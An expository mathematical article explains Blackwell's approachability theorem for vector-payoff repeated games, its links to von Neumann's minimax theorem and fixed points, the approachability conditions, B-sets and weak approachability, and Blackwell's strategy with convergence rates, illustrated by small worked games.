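# Blackwell's approachability theorem, the minimax theorem and constructive fixed points

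## Scalar payoffs, vector payoffs and the minimax theorem

Blackwell's approachability theorem concerns two players who repeat a game in which each round produces a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. It gives a test for whether one player can steer the average of those vectors into a chosen set, whatever the other player does, and a strategy for doing so. The theorem comes from Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) and was modeled on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games whose payoff is a single number.

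The learner is the player who steers, and the opponent is the other player. The opponent may play in any way, including deliberately against the learner.

### Zero-sum games and their value

In a two-person zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players have finitely many actions, a matrix describes the whole game: the learner picks a row, the opponent picks a column, neither sees the other's choice, and the opponent pays the learner the entry where they cross. Here is an example from Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*:

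| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays top | 3 | 0 |
| Learner plays bottom | 1 | 4 |

A learner who always plays bottom gets at least 1, while top guarantees nothing. An opponent who always plays left limits the learner's payoff to 3, while right allows a payoff of 4. These fixed choices leave open which payoffs between 1 and 3 the learner can guarantee.

The players can narrow the gap by choosing at random. A mixed action is a list of probabilities, one for each action. If the learner plays top with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against left and 4(1 − p) against right. The first rises with p and the second falls, and they meet at p = 1/2, where both equal 2. If the opponent plays left with probability q, the learner expects 3q from top and 4 − 3q from bottom, which are equal at q = 2/3, where both are again 2. So the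 learner can secure an expected payoff of 2, and the opponent can hold it to 2. This number is the value of the game. Some games don't require mixing. If the rows are (2, 3) and (1, 0), the learner gets at least 2 by playing top, and the opponent holds the learner to at most 2 by playing left, so the value is 2.

Now let p and q stand for the players' whole lists of probabilities, and write f(p,q) for the learner's expected payoff. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy"), proved that every finite game of this kind has a value v:

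max over p of min over q of f(p,q) = v = min over q of max over p of f(p,q).

This was not obvious. Émile Borel wrote on such games in the early 1920s and, according to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, suspected that some of them might have no value even with mixed actions.

In "max over p of min over q" the learner fixes p and the opponent answers knowing p, while in "min over q of max over p" the opponent fixes q and the learner answers. Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that von Neumann arrived at these quantities by supposing, against the rules of the game, that one player knew the other's choice, and working out what the player whose choice was known should then do. The learner can guarantee at least as much by moving second as by moving first. With unmixed actions the difference can be large (1 against 3 in the table). When both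 players may mix, the difference disappears, so the learner loses nothing by announcing the probabilities p in advance, but if it had to reveal the row it had drawn, its guarantee would be 1 again.

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, state the minimax theorem in a form that is easy to compare with the vector case. For any number c, if the learner has a reply to every q that earns at least c, where the reply may depend on q, then a single p earns at least c against every q. In 1958 Maurice Sion extended the theorem to players who choose from any compact convex sets (roughly, bounded sets that include their edges and every straight segment between two of their points). His version holds for any continuous payoff that is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's.

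### The diagonal game

With vector payoffs, "at least c" has no meaning, since neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is larger than the other. It is natural to ask instead whether the learner can ensure that f(p,q) lies in a target set S. For scalar payoffs, S = [c, ∞) gives the original question.

Abernethy and colleagues use a small game to show that the minimax theorem fails for vector payoffs. The learner picks a number p in [0,1], the opponent picks a number q in [0,1], and the payoff is the pair (p,q). The target is the diagonal, where p = q. (This can also be read as a game in which each player has two actions, 0 and 1, p and q are the probabilities of playing 1, and the payoff records both players' actions.) A learner who knows q can hit the target by playing p = q, but one who has to commit first cannot guarantee this, because the opponent can then choose a different q.

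The point (p,q) lies at distance |p − q|/√2 from the diagonal. If the learner moves first, the opponent can answer p with the farther end of the interval, which is at least 1/2 from p. The best distance the learner can guarantee is therefore 1/(2√2), about 0.35, by choosing p = 1/2. If the learner moves second, it can choose p = q and make the distance zero.

Sion's theorem does not apply here. The opponent chooses q to make the distance large, so the theorem would need the distance to be concave in q, but |p − q| is convex in q, with its minimum at q = p and increasing in both directions. The opponent can therefore miss the diagonal on either side. Playing p = 0 rules out p > q, and playing p = 1 rules out p < q, but no single p rules out both.

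### What repetition changes

In a single round, the learner needs one p that keeps the payoff in the target set S against every q, and in general no such p exists (Kroer 2020, *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*). Blackwell considered repeated play, where the learner sees what the opponent did in earlier rounds and only the average payoff has to come close to S. Errors in different rounds can then cancel. In the diagonal game, for example, rounds with p above q can make up for rounds with p below q. The learner still commits first in every round, so it cannot respond to the current q, but it can respond to earlier rounds. Blackwell showed that this is enough for a closed convex target if, for each q, a learner who knew q could choose a p that puts the payoff in S.

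The lecture note *Approachability in Two-Player Games* proves that, for scalar payoffs, the learner can guarantee a long-run average of at least c exactly when it can guarantee at least c in one round. This holds because the learner can keep the average at v or above by repeating its optimal p, and the opponent can keep it at v or below by repeating its optimal q.

Repetition also does not help a learner who gets no information about the opponent's past choices. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, work from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, Katz proved that such a learner can bring the average payoff into a closed set S only if some single mixed action already keeps the expected payoff in S against everything the opponent can do. In the diagonal game, for example, the learner produces the same average p whether the opponent plays 0 in every round or 1 in every round, and p cannot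 be close to both 0 and 1. Approaching S without such a mixed action can become possible only when the learner both averages over rounds and observes the opponent's past choices.

### Halfspaces and projections

Halfspaces help connect the vector problem to the scalar one. A halfspace is the set of all points z with ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ c, for some nonzero vector λ and number c, where ⟨λ,z⟩ = λ₁z₁ + … + λ_d z_d is the inner product. It consists of a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. On the number line, "earn at least 2" is the halfspace with λ = −1 and c = −2. In the diagonal game, "p is at most q" is the halfspace with λ = (1, −1) and c = 0.

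A payoff f(p,q) lies in the halfspace {x : ⟨λ,x⟩ ≤ c} exactly when the number ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩ is at most c. This number is the payoff of a zero-sum game in which the learner is now the minimizing player, so von Neumann's theorem applies. If for every q the learner has a p that keeps the number at or below c, then a single p does so for all q. Such a p is called a forcing action for the halfspace. In the diagonal game, p = 0 is a forcing action for the halfspace p ≤ q, since q is never negative, and p = 1 is one for the opposite halfspace.

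Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, proves that the order of moves does not matter for halfspaces, and uses an imaginary third player to explain why the argument fails for other convex targets. A closed convex set S is the intersection of all the halfspaces that contain it, so a payoff misses S exactly when it falls outside at least one of them. The third player picks that halfspace, and so is in effect on the opponent's side. Their joint problem need not be concave in the way a minimax theorem requires. When S is itself a halfspace, the third player has no choice to make, so this difficulty does not arise.

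The other piece of geometry is projection. The projection of a point x onto a closed convex set S is the point of S nearest to x; write it π(x). There is always exactly one. Closedness ensures that a nearest point exists, and convexity rules out ties, because the midpoint between two equally near points would be nearer still. The projection also satisfies an inequality on which much of what follows depends:

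⟨x − π(x), z − π(x)⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in S.

To see why, suppose the inner product were positive for some z in S. By convexity, a short step from π(x) towards z would stay inside S, and it would end closer to x than π(x) is, which contradicts the choice of π(x). So when x is outside S, the halfspace with λ = x − π(x) and c = ⟨λ,π(x)⟩ contains all of S but not x. For the diagonal and the point x = (0.9, 0.3), the projection is (0.6, 0.6) and λ is (0.3, −0.3), so the halfspace is again "p is at most q".

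Karlin and Peres prove von Neumann's theorem by separating a point from a convex set in this way. In outline, let A be the payoff matrix, so that Aq lists the payoff of each of the learner's rows against q. Suppose the learner can answer every q with a positive payoff, which means that Aq always has a positive entry. Let K be the set of all vectors Aq + u, where u has no negative entries. K is closed and convex, and it does not contain the origin, because Aq + u = 0 would leave Aq without a positive entry. Let z be the projection of the origin onto K. The inequality above gives ⟨z,w⟩ ≥ ⟨z,z⟩ > 0 for every w in K. No entry of z can be negative, since a large enough u in that position would make ⟨z,w⟩ negative. Dividing z by the sum of its entries therefore gives a mixed action that earns a positive payoff against every q. Applying the same argument after subtracting c from every entry of A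 shows that if the learner can answer every q with a payoff above c, some mixed action earns more than c against every q. The equality of the two expressions follows.

The earlier table illustrates the proof. With c = 1, the vectors Aq run along the segment from (−1, 3) to (2, 0), and the point of K nearest the origin is (1, 1). Rescaling this point gives (1/2, 1/2), the learner's optimal mixed action.

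### Fixed points

A fixed point of a map φ is a point x with φ(x) = x. L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910 that every continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one. The theorem can fail without these conditions. The map x ↦ x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is unbounded, and a quarter turn has none on a circle without its interior, which is not convex.

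Kjeldsen finds that von Neumann's 1928 proof of the minimax theorem does not mention fixed points, contrary to a common account in the literature. The proof does contain a step that later readers could recognise as a fixed-point result. For a choice ξ of one player, take the other player's best answers to ξ, and then the first player's best answers to those. Von Neumann showed that some ξ belongs to its own resulting set, which makes it a fixed point of a set-valued map. He made the link explicit only in a 1937 paper on an expanding economy, where he proved a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem and derived the existence of a minimax solution from it.

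The minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games does not need such a strong tool. It is equivalent to the duality theorem of linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, and computers routinely solve linear programs. Dantzig's *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (1956) appeared in the same volume of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* as Blackwell's theorem.

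Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no way to find it. On an interval, φ(x) − x is at least zero at the left end and at most zero at the right end, so it is zero somewhere in between, and repeatedly halving the interval narrows down the location. In higher dimensions there is no such simple search. Iterating φ can fail even on an interval. The map φ(x) = 1 − x on [0,1] has its fixed point at 1/2, but iterating from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Iteration is guaranteed to converge if φ shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below one, but this condition is much stronger than the continuity Brouwer assumed.

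## Testing whether a target set can be approached

A learner who wants the average payoff in a target set S first has to know whether the opponent can prevent it. Blackwell answered this completely for closed convex sets and gave two quite different conditions to check. For other closed sets, he gave only a sufficient condition. A full characterisation came later, but it is harder to apply.

### Approachable and excludable sets

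Let x_t be the average payoff after t rounds. Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies*, state Blackwell's two definitions. A set S is approachable if the learner has a strategy such that, for every ε > 0, there is a round N after which x_t stays within ε of S, with probability as close to 1 as desired, whatever the opponent does. The same strategy must work for every ε, and N may depend on ε but not on the opponent, so the guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy. A set S is excludable if the opponent has a strategy and a fixed δ > 0 such that, whatever the learner does, x_t stays at least δ away from S from some round on, again with probability as close to 1 as desired.

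Some authors, including As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009) in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games*, let the learner's strategy depend on ε and bound only the expected distance. Perchet (2013) explains in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* why letting the strategy depend on ε does not change which closed sets are approachable.

The probabilities come from the random draws of actions and can be set aside. Telgarsky proves that a set is approachable with drawn actions exactly when it is approachable in the game whose payoff each round is the expected value f(p,q). This holds because the difference between the average drawn payoff and the average expected payoff tends to zero, however the players choose their probabilities. Below, the payoff of each round is therefore f(p,q). Any set that contains an approachable set is also approachable, and only the points of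 S that can occur as average payoffs matter, so we can assume S is bounded.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the players choose p and q from compact convex sets, f is linear in each of them, and S is nonempty, closed and convex. Blackwell's theorem is that these three statements are equivalent:

- S is approachable.
- Every halfspace containing S has a forcing action (the halfspace condition).
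- For every q the learner has a reply p with f(p,q) in S (the response condition).

Modern authors differ in which version they call Blackwell's theorem. *Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, 2023) and *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) use the halfspace condition. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) uses the response condition, which it calls "Blackwell's dual condition".

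**From the halfspace condition to approachability.** Suppose x_t lies outside S, and let π be its projection onto S. The halfspace of points z with ⟨x_t − π, z − π⟩ ≤ 0 contains S, so it has a forcing action, and the learner plays it. Let g be the resulting payoff. The new average is (t·x_t + g)/(t + 1), and its distance d_{t+1} from S is at most its distance from π. Expanding the square gives

(t + 1)² d²_{t+1} ≤ t² d²_t + ‖g − π‖² + 2t ⟨x_t − π, g − π⟩.

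The last term is at most zero because g lies in the halfspace. If x_t is in S, then π = x_t and the term is zero whatever the learner plays. Payoffs and projections are bounded, so ‖g − π‖ is at most some constant D. Adding up the inequalities gives t² d²_t ≤ tD², so d_t ≤ D/√t, which goes to zero at a rate that does not depend on the opponent.

Every approachable closed convex set S satisfies the response condition. To see this, suppose some q₀ has no reply, and let R(q₀) be the set of all payoffs f(p,q₀) the learner can obtain against it. This set is compact, convex and disjoint from S, so it lies at some distance δ > 0 from S. If the opponent plays q₀ in every round, every payoff lies in R(q₀). Because R(q₀) is convex, the average payoff also lies there and stays at least δ away from S. S is therefore excludable, and it follows that every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable.

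The response condition implies the halfspace condition. If S lies in the halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ c, then for every q the learner has a reply p with f(p,q) in S, and hence with ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩ ≤ c. This reply may depend on q, but von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to the scalar game with payoff ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩, gives a single action p that satisfies the inequality for every q.

This last step, from the response condition back to the halfspace condition, is the only one that needs the minimax theorem, because it reverses the order of moves. Approachability implies the halfspace condition directly. Suppose some halfspace {x : ⟨λ,x⟩ ≤ c} containing S has no forcing action. Then for every p the opponent has a q with ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩ > c, and by compactness q can be chosen so that the excess is at least some fixed positive amount. An opponent who knows the learner's strategy can work out p in each round and choose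 such a q. This keeps the average payoff at least a fixed distance outside the halfspace, so S is not approachable. Approachability and the halfspace condition are therefore equivalent without any minimax theorem, and both imply the response condition.

Perchet extends the equivalence with the response condition to bounded nonlinear payoffs, provided that the set of payoffs available against each q has a compact, convex closure and that each projected scalar game has a value.

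### The one-dimensional case

When the payoff is a single number, the closed convex sets are the closed intervals, and the only halfspaces are the half-lines [a, ∞) and (−∞, b]. Let v be the value of the game when the learner tries to make the payoff large, and w the value when it tries to make the same payoff small:

w = min over p of max over q of f(p,q).

The half-line [a, ∞) has a forcing action exactly when a ≤ v, and (−∞, b] has one exactly when b ≥ w. An interval [a, b] is therefore approachable exactly when a ≤ v and b ≥ w. For the target [c, ∞), the equivalence of the response condition and the halfspace condition is von Neumann's minimax theorem. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) describes the approachability of halfspaces as equivalent to the minimax theorem.

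The values v and w differ in the earlier game with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0). There v = 2, and w = 1 because a learner who minimises can hold the payoff to 1 by playing bottom. A single number c is an approachable target exactly when 1 ≤ c ≤ 2. The response condition gives the same answer. If the opponent plays left with probability q, the learner's expected payoffs run from q (bottom) to 3 − q (top), and only the numbers from 1 to 2 lie in this interval for every q.

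The set {1.2} is approachable in repeated play, even though no single mixed action gives an expected payoff of exactly 1.2 against both left and right. To get 1.2 in one round, the learner must play top with probability 0.2 against left and 0.4 against right. Repetition does not help in this way when the target is a half-line.

### Which condition to check

The response condition is usually easier to check by hand, because the learner knows q when choosing p. Telgarsky illustrates the difference with a game in which each player picks one of two actions. The payoff is (1, 0) if both pick the first action, (0, 1) if both pick the second, and (0, 0) if they differ. If the learner picks the first action with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the expected payoff is (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)). The target is the set of points (a, a) with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2, so the two kinds of match should occur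 equally often. The reply p = 1 − q gives (q(1 − q), q(1 − q)), which is in the target for every q, so the target is approachable.

The halfspace condition requires a forcing action for every halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ c that contains the target, which means c ≥ 0 and c ≥ (λ₁ + λ₂)/2. When the learner plays p, the opponent can choose any payoff on the segment from (p, 0) to (0, 1 − p). So p is a forcing action if both endpoints lie in the halfspace, that is, if λ₁p ≤ c and λ₂(1 − p) ≤ c. If λ₁ ≤ 0, then p = 1 works, and if λ₂ ≤ 0, then p = 0 works. If both are positive, p = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) works, because it makes both left-hand sides equal to λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is at most (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 and so at most c.

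Finding forcing actions is worth the extra work because the learner plays them in the strategy from the proof, whereas a reply to q does not directly help a learner who does not know q. A common method is to prove approachability through the response condition and then look for a formula for the forcing actions. To prove that a set is *not* approachable, it is enough to find one q without a reply.

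Even when S has finitely many flat sides, checking only the halfspaces that define them is not enough. Suppose the learner's two actions yield (0, 1) and (1, 0) whatever the opponent does, and S is the set where both coordinates are at most zero. One action forces z₁ ≤ 0 and the other forces z₂ ≤ 0. But z₁ + z₂ is 1 in every round, so no action forces z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0. That halfspace also contains S, so S is not approachable.

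For a given λ, finding a forcing action or showing that none exists means solving a zero-sum game, which is a linear program. For a given q and a target with flat sides, finding a reply is also a linear program. The hard part is covering every λ or every q. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, proved that checking Blackwell's conditions is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no one knows a fast algorithm), even when the target is a single point. They also found that, for a variant in which the players move one after the other, an approximate check takes polynomial time if the dimension of the payoff vector is fixed. In the plane, for instance, a program can solve one game for each direction λ in a fine grid, but the number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

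A closed convex set that fails the test still comes with a best possible guarantee. Let δ be the largest, over all q, of the distances from S that the learner cannot avoid against q:

δ = max over q of min over p of d(f(p,q), S).

The set of points within δ of S is closed and convex and satisfies the response condition by construction, so it is approachable. An opponent who repeats the maximising q keeps the average at least δ away from S, so no smaller enlargement of S is approachable. Perchet shows that the learner doesn't need to compute δ, because running the strategy from the proof on S itself brings the average within δ of S in the limit.

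All this assumes that the learner can keep track of the average payoff, an assumption Katz relaxed. The response condition remains the right test for a learner who sees the opponent's past choices but does not remember its own. The same holds for a learner who receives only a random signal after each round, provided the signal distributions for different action pairs are linearly independent. This independence lets the learner estimate the frequencies of the action pairs from those of the signals. With poorer signals, a convex set can be neither approachable nor excludable, and *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives an example.

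### Closed sets that are not convex

If the target set is not convex, the response condition does not guarantee approachability. In Telgarsky's matching game, let the target consist of the points (a, 0) and (0, a) with a between 1/2 and 1. The response condition holds because the learner can reply to q ≥ 1/2 with p = 1, which gives (q, 0), and to q < 1/2 with p = 0, which gives (0, 1 − q). But the game is symmetric, so the opponent can approach the diagonal just as the learner can. The diagonal is about 0.35 away from the target, so the opponent can exclude the target.

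The geometric half of the theorem carries over better to general closed sets. The proof that the halfspace condition implies approachability uses only the distance to one nearest point π, so it doesn't need the halfspace to contain S. This gives Blackwell's sufficient condition. A closed set S is a *B-set* if, for every z outside S, there is a point π of S nearest to z such that the halfspace of points y with ⟨z − π, y − π⟩ ≤ 0 has a forcing action. The same calculation shows that every B-set is approachable. When S is not convex, z may have several nearest points, and parts of S may lie outside this halfspace.

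Lehrer and Solan give an example of such a set in the plane. If the learner plays top, the payoff is (2, 2) against left and (−1, −1) against right. If it plays bottom, the payoff is (−1, 1) against left and (1, −1) against right. The target is a V formed by the segments from the origin to (2, 2) and from the origin to (1, −1). Playing top keeps every payoff on the line z₁ = z₂, so top is a forcing action whenever the nearest point lies inside the first segment. Bottom is likewise a forcing action when the nearest point lies inside the second segment. Each action is also forcing when the nearest point is the far end of its segment.

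The remaining points are those whose nearest point in the V is the corner. Up to scale, these are z = (−1, β) with β between −1 and 1, and the halfspace to force is −z₁ + βz₂ ≤ 0. Playing top with probability a forces this halfspace when a lies between (1 + β)/(3 − β) and (1 + β)/2, a range that is never empty. For example, when β = 0, a = 2/5 makes the expected first coordinate 1/5 whatever the opponent does. The V is therefore a B-set. Lehrer and Solan state that it is also minimal, meaning that no smaller closed subset is approachable.

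Approaching such a set requires remembering more than a fixed number of past rounds. Lehrer and Solan had shown in a companion paper that strategies with a fixed recall length can approach a closed set if and only if it contains a convex approachable set. Every convex subset of the V lies within one of its two arms, and neither arm is approachable. The opponent can keep the learner from approaching the arm towards (2, 2) by always playing right, and the arm towards (1, −1) by always playing left. Against a learner with limited recall, the opponent can even exclude the V.

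Being a B-set is sufficient for approachability but not necessary, because adding points to an approachable set leaves it approachable but can break the B-set condition. A set S is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) credits this result to Hou (1971) and Spinat (2002). Telgarsky describes Spinat's paper, *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability*, as a rediscovery of Hou's theorem.

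Perchet outlines Spinat's proof of necessity. Any compact approachable set contains a minimal one, found by intersecting smaller and smaller approachable sets. Suppose the minimal set M is not a B-set. Then there is a point e of M and a direction u such that the open ball centred at e + u that just touches e contains no point of M, while the learner has no forcing action for the halfspace ⟨u, z − e⟩ ≤ 0. By the minimax theorem, a single q₀ gives a payoff strictly outside this halfspace against every p. Whenever the average comes close to e, the opponent can play q₀ for a while, which moves the average into this ball and away from M. A learner who approaches M must therefore stay clear of e in the long run, and so also approaches M with a small neighbourhood of e removed. This contradicts the minimality of M. Telgarsky judged Spinat's proof of a lemma about limits of approachable sets to be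 incomplete and proved a stronger version by other means.

Knowing that S contains a B-set is less useful than knowing that S is one, because the learner still has to find the B-set. In the matching game, a learner who always plays p approaches the segment from (p, 0) to (0, 1 − p). Telgarsky takes two such segments and cuts a small piece out of one. The union is approachable because it contains the intact segment. But a learner who always heads for the nearest point of the union may end up on the damaged segment, where the opponent can keep the average payoff on the cut-off part for any length of time and then push it out of the union. Telgarsky sees no tractable way for a general strategy to detect such traps.

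Approachability can be tested numerically for sets of low dimension. The test relies on a proof by As Soulaimani and colleagues that B-sets coincide with the *discriminating domains* of a game in continuous time. The learner can keep a moving point inside such a domain forever if the learner sees the opponent's current choice. Numerical methods can compute the largest discriminating domain inside a given closed set, and the set is approachable exactly when that domain is not empty.

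### Sets that are neither, and weak approachability

A closed convex set is always approachable or excludable, but Blackwell gave an example of a set that is neither. This can happen in a small game where top always yields (0, 0), while bottom yields (1, 0) against left and (1, 1) against right. The first coordinate of the average is the share of rounds in which the learner played bottom, and the second is the share in which the learner played bottom and the opponent played right. Let S consist of two vertical segments, A and B. On A, the first coordinate is 1/2 and the second runs from 0 to 1/4. On B, the first coordinate is 1 and the second runs from 1/4 to 1.

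S is not approachable. Late in the game the average moves only a little in each round, so it cannot cross from one segment to the other without leaving the neighbourhood of S. The learner would therefore have to keep the average near one segment. To stay near A, the learner must play bottom half the time, and if the opponent then always plays right, the second coordinate rises towards 1/2. To stay near B, the learner must play bottom almost always, and if the opponent then always plays left, the second coordinate sinks towards 0.

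But S is not excludable either. For any large even N, the learner can play bottom for the first N/2 rounds. If the opponent has played right in at least half of those rounds, the learner keeps playing bottom, and after N rounds the average is on B. Otherwise the learner switches to top, and after N rounds the average is on A. So the opponent cannot keep the average away from S from some round on, even though the learner cannot make it stay in S.

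Letting the learner's strategy depend on the number of rounds N gives a weaker notion of approachability. A set S is *weakly approachable* if, for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, the learner has a strategy that brings the average within ε of S at round N. Weak excludability is the corresponding property for the opponent. Blackwell conjectured that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, and Vieille proved it in *Weak Approachability* (1992).

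Vieille's proof uses differential games, in which two players control the motion of a point in continuous time. As Soulaimani and colleagues describe the steps, Vieille first replaced the random draws by the mixed actions themselves. If a game lasts a large number N of rounds, each round adds only f(p,q)/N to the final average, so the play looks like a point that starts at the origin and moves with velocity f(p,q) for one unit of time. The learner wants this point to end close to S, and the opponent wants it to end far away. Such a game, with a fixed duration, has a value. Up to arbitrarily small errors, the learner can guarantee that the final distance from S is at most this value, and the opponent can guarantee that it is at least this value. If the value is zero, S is weakly approachable, and if it is positive, S is weakly excludable. The last step is to translate the strategies back into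 the repeated game.

### Dropping the minimax property

To find out how much of this depends on the minimax theorem, Telgarsky let the two players choose from arbitrary sets, with any bounded function f as the payoff. In such a game, the learner may have no forcing action for a halfspace that touches S, even if it has one for every slightly larger halfspace. Telgarsky therefore relaxed the definition of a B-set. For each z outside S and each point π of S nearest to z, the learner must have a forcing action for every halfspace that contains π and whose boundary crosses the segment from π to z at a right angle, at a point other than π. With this definition, the theorem of Hou and Spinat, that a set is approachable exactly when it contains a compact B-set, holds without any minimax property.

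The reason is the order of the quantifiers in the definition of approachability. The learner's strategy is chosen first and the opponent may know it, so the learner in effect moves first in every round. A forcing action is by definition one that works when the learner moves first, and no step of the argument reverses this order.

The order does matter when the opponent has to commit first. Telgarsky calls a set S *avoidable* if the opponent has a strategy and a fixed ε > 0 such that, against every learner, the average is more than ε away from S in infinitely many rounds. This is weaker than excludability, because the average may return to S in between. If ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩ has the minimax property for every λ, then every set is either approachable or avoidable, but not both.

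To construct the opponent's strategy, Telgarsky removes from S small balls around the points from which the opponent can drive the average out, then repeats this on what remains with ever finer tolerances. Either a nonempty core survives every step, and the learner can approach it, or nothing is left after finitely many steps. In the second case, the opponent pushes the average out of S through the removed layers, one after another. By the minimax property, the opponent can do this without knowing the learner's choice in advance. In the two-segment example, the opponent can keep the average away from S by playing right whenever it is near A and left whenever it is near B.

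Without the minimax property, a set can be neither approachable nor avoidable, even when payoffs are single numbers. Suppose both players must choose 0 or 1 without randomising, the payoff is 1 if the choices agree and 0 if they differ, and the learner wants an average of at most 1/2. Whichever player commits to a strategy first fails, because an opponent who knows the learner's strategy can match every choice and make the average 1, while a learner who knows the opponent's strategy can mismatch every choice and make it 0. The response condition still holds, since the learner can answer each of the opponent's choices with a payoff of 0. If the players may randomise, the value of the game is 1/2, and the learner reaches the target by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability.

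## Running Blackwell's strategy

Blackwell's strategy, the one used in the proof above, turns the vector problem into a sequence of scalar zero-sum games, one per round.

### One round, step by step

The learner may open with any action. Suppose the average payoff after t rounds is x_t. Round t + 1 then goes as follows:

1. Project x_t onto S to get the nearest point π.
2. If x_t = π, the average is already in S. Play any action and go to step 5.
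3. Otherwise set λ = x_t − π and c = ⟨λ,π⟩. The halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ c contains S and touches it at π.
4. Play the p that makes the largest value of ⟨λ,f(p,q)⟩ over all q as small as possible. If S is approachable, this largest value is at most c, so p is a forcing action.
5. Observe the payoff g and replace the average by x_t + (g − x_t)/(t + 1).

The learner needs to store only x_t and t. It needs to know f for step 4 but does not need to see the opponent's actions. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) accordingly defines the learner's algorithm as a function of past payoffs alone.

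As Perchet points out, each round costs one projection and one linear program. With m actions for the learner and n for the opponent, the program looks for probabilities p_1, …, p_m and the smallest number v such that

p_1⟨λ,f(1,j)⟩ + … + p_m⟨λ,f(m,j)⟩ ≤ v for every opponent action j.

The linear program has m + 1 unknowns and n such inequalities. How much computation the projection takes depends on S. If S consists of the vectors with no positive entry, the learner replaces the positive entries of x_t with zero. If S is a ball, the learner rescales a vector, and if S has many flat sides, the learner solves a quadratic program. A later variant avoids projections.

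Running the strategy can be easy even when testing approachability is NP-hard, because the learner only needs forcing actions for the halfspaces that come up during play. In Telgarsky's matching game, the forcing action for some halfspaces is a mixture with p = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), but the strategy never uses it. The two coordinates of the average add up to at most 1, so the nearest point of the target is always ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2), and λ is a multiple of (1, −1). So the learner plays the second action when the first kind of match has happened more often than the second, and the first action when it has happened less often.

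### The rate

The distance from the total payoff t·x_t to the set tS, which is S enlarged t times, is t·d_t. By the proof above, (t·d_t)² grows by at most D² per round, where D is an upper bound on ‖g − π‖, so d_t ≤ D/√t. In the worst case, g − π is perpendicular to x_t − π. The squared lengths then add by Pythagoras' theorem, so t·d_t grows like √t, and dividing by t leaves 1/√t. With D = 1, the distance is at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

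If no payoff and no point of S is longer than R, then D is at most 2R, which gives the bound 2R/√t that Rigollet and Forrow (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, prove for convex sets. The constant is better if S is a cone, meaning that it contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. In that case ⟨x_t − π, π⟩ = 0, so π drops out of the calculation. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) states the resulting bound in terms of the payoffs that occurred:

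d_t ≤ (1/t) √(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_t‖²).

This is at most R/√t, and it is smaller if many payoffs were small.

The program in step 4 does not have to be solved exactly. Suppose the learner's action in round s + 1 only guarantees ⟨x_s − π, g − π⟩ ≤ ε_s. The recursion from the proof then gives

d²_t ≤ D²/t + (2/t²)(1·ε_1 + 2·ε_2 + … + (t − 1)·ε_{t−1}).

With errors of size 1/s, the second term is at most 2/t, and the rate remains 1/√t. With a constant error ε, the distance may stay near √ε. Perchet proves a bound of this kind and shows that the expected distance goes to zero whenever the errors do.

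### The diagonal game by hand

In the diagonal game, the payoff is (p,q) and the target is the set where p = q. The average payoff consists of the learner's average action and the opponent's. If the learner's is larger, the halfspace is "p is at most q", and the forcing action is 0. If it is smaller, the forcing action is 1. The strategy therefore comes down to one rule: play 0 if your average exceeds the opponent's, otherwise 1. (In a tie any action is allowed.) Here are five rounds in which the learner opens with 0:

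| Round | Learner | Opponent | Average payoff | Distance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1) | 0.354 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (2/3, 2/3) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (3/4, 1/2) | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | (3/5, 3/5) | 0 |

To find the rate, let e_t be the sum of the learner's actions minus the sum of the opponent's. The distance from the diagonal is |e_t|/(t√2). If e_t is positive, the learner plays 0, and e_t falls by at most 1. Otherwise the learner plays 1, and e_t rises by at most 1. So e_t stays between −1 and 1, and the distance is at most 1/(t√2). After 100 rounds this bound is 0.007, while the general bound with D = √2 is 0.14.

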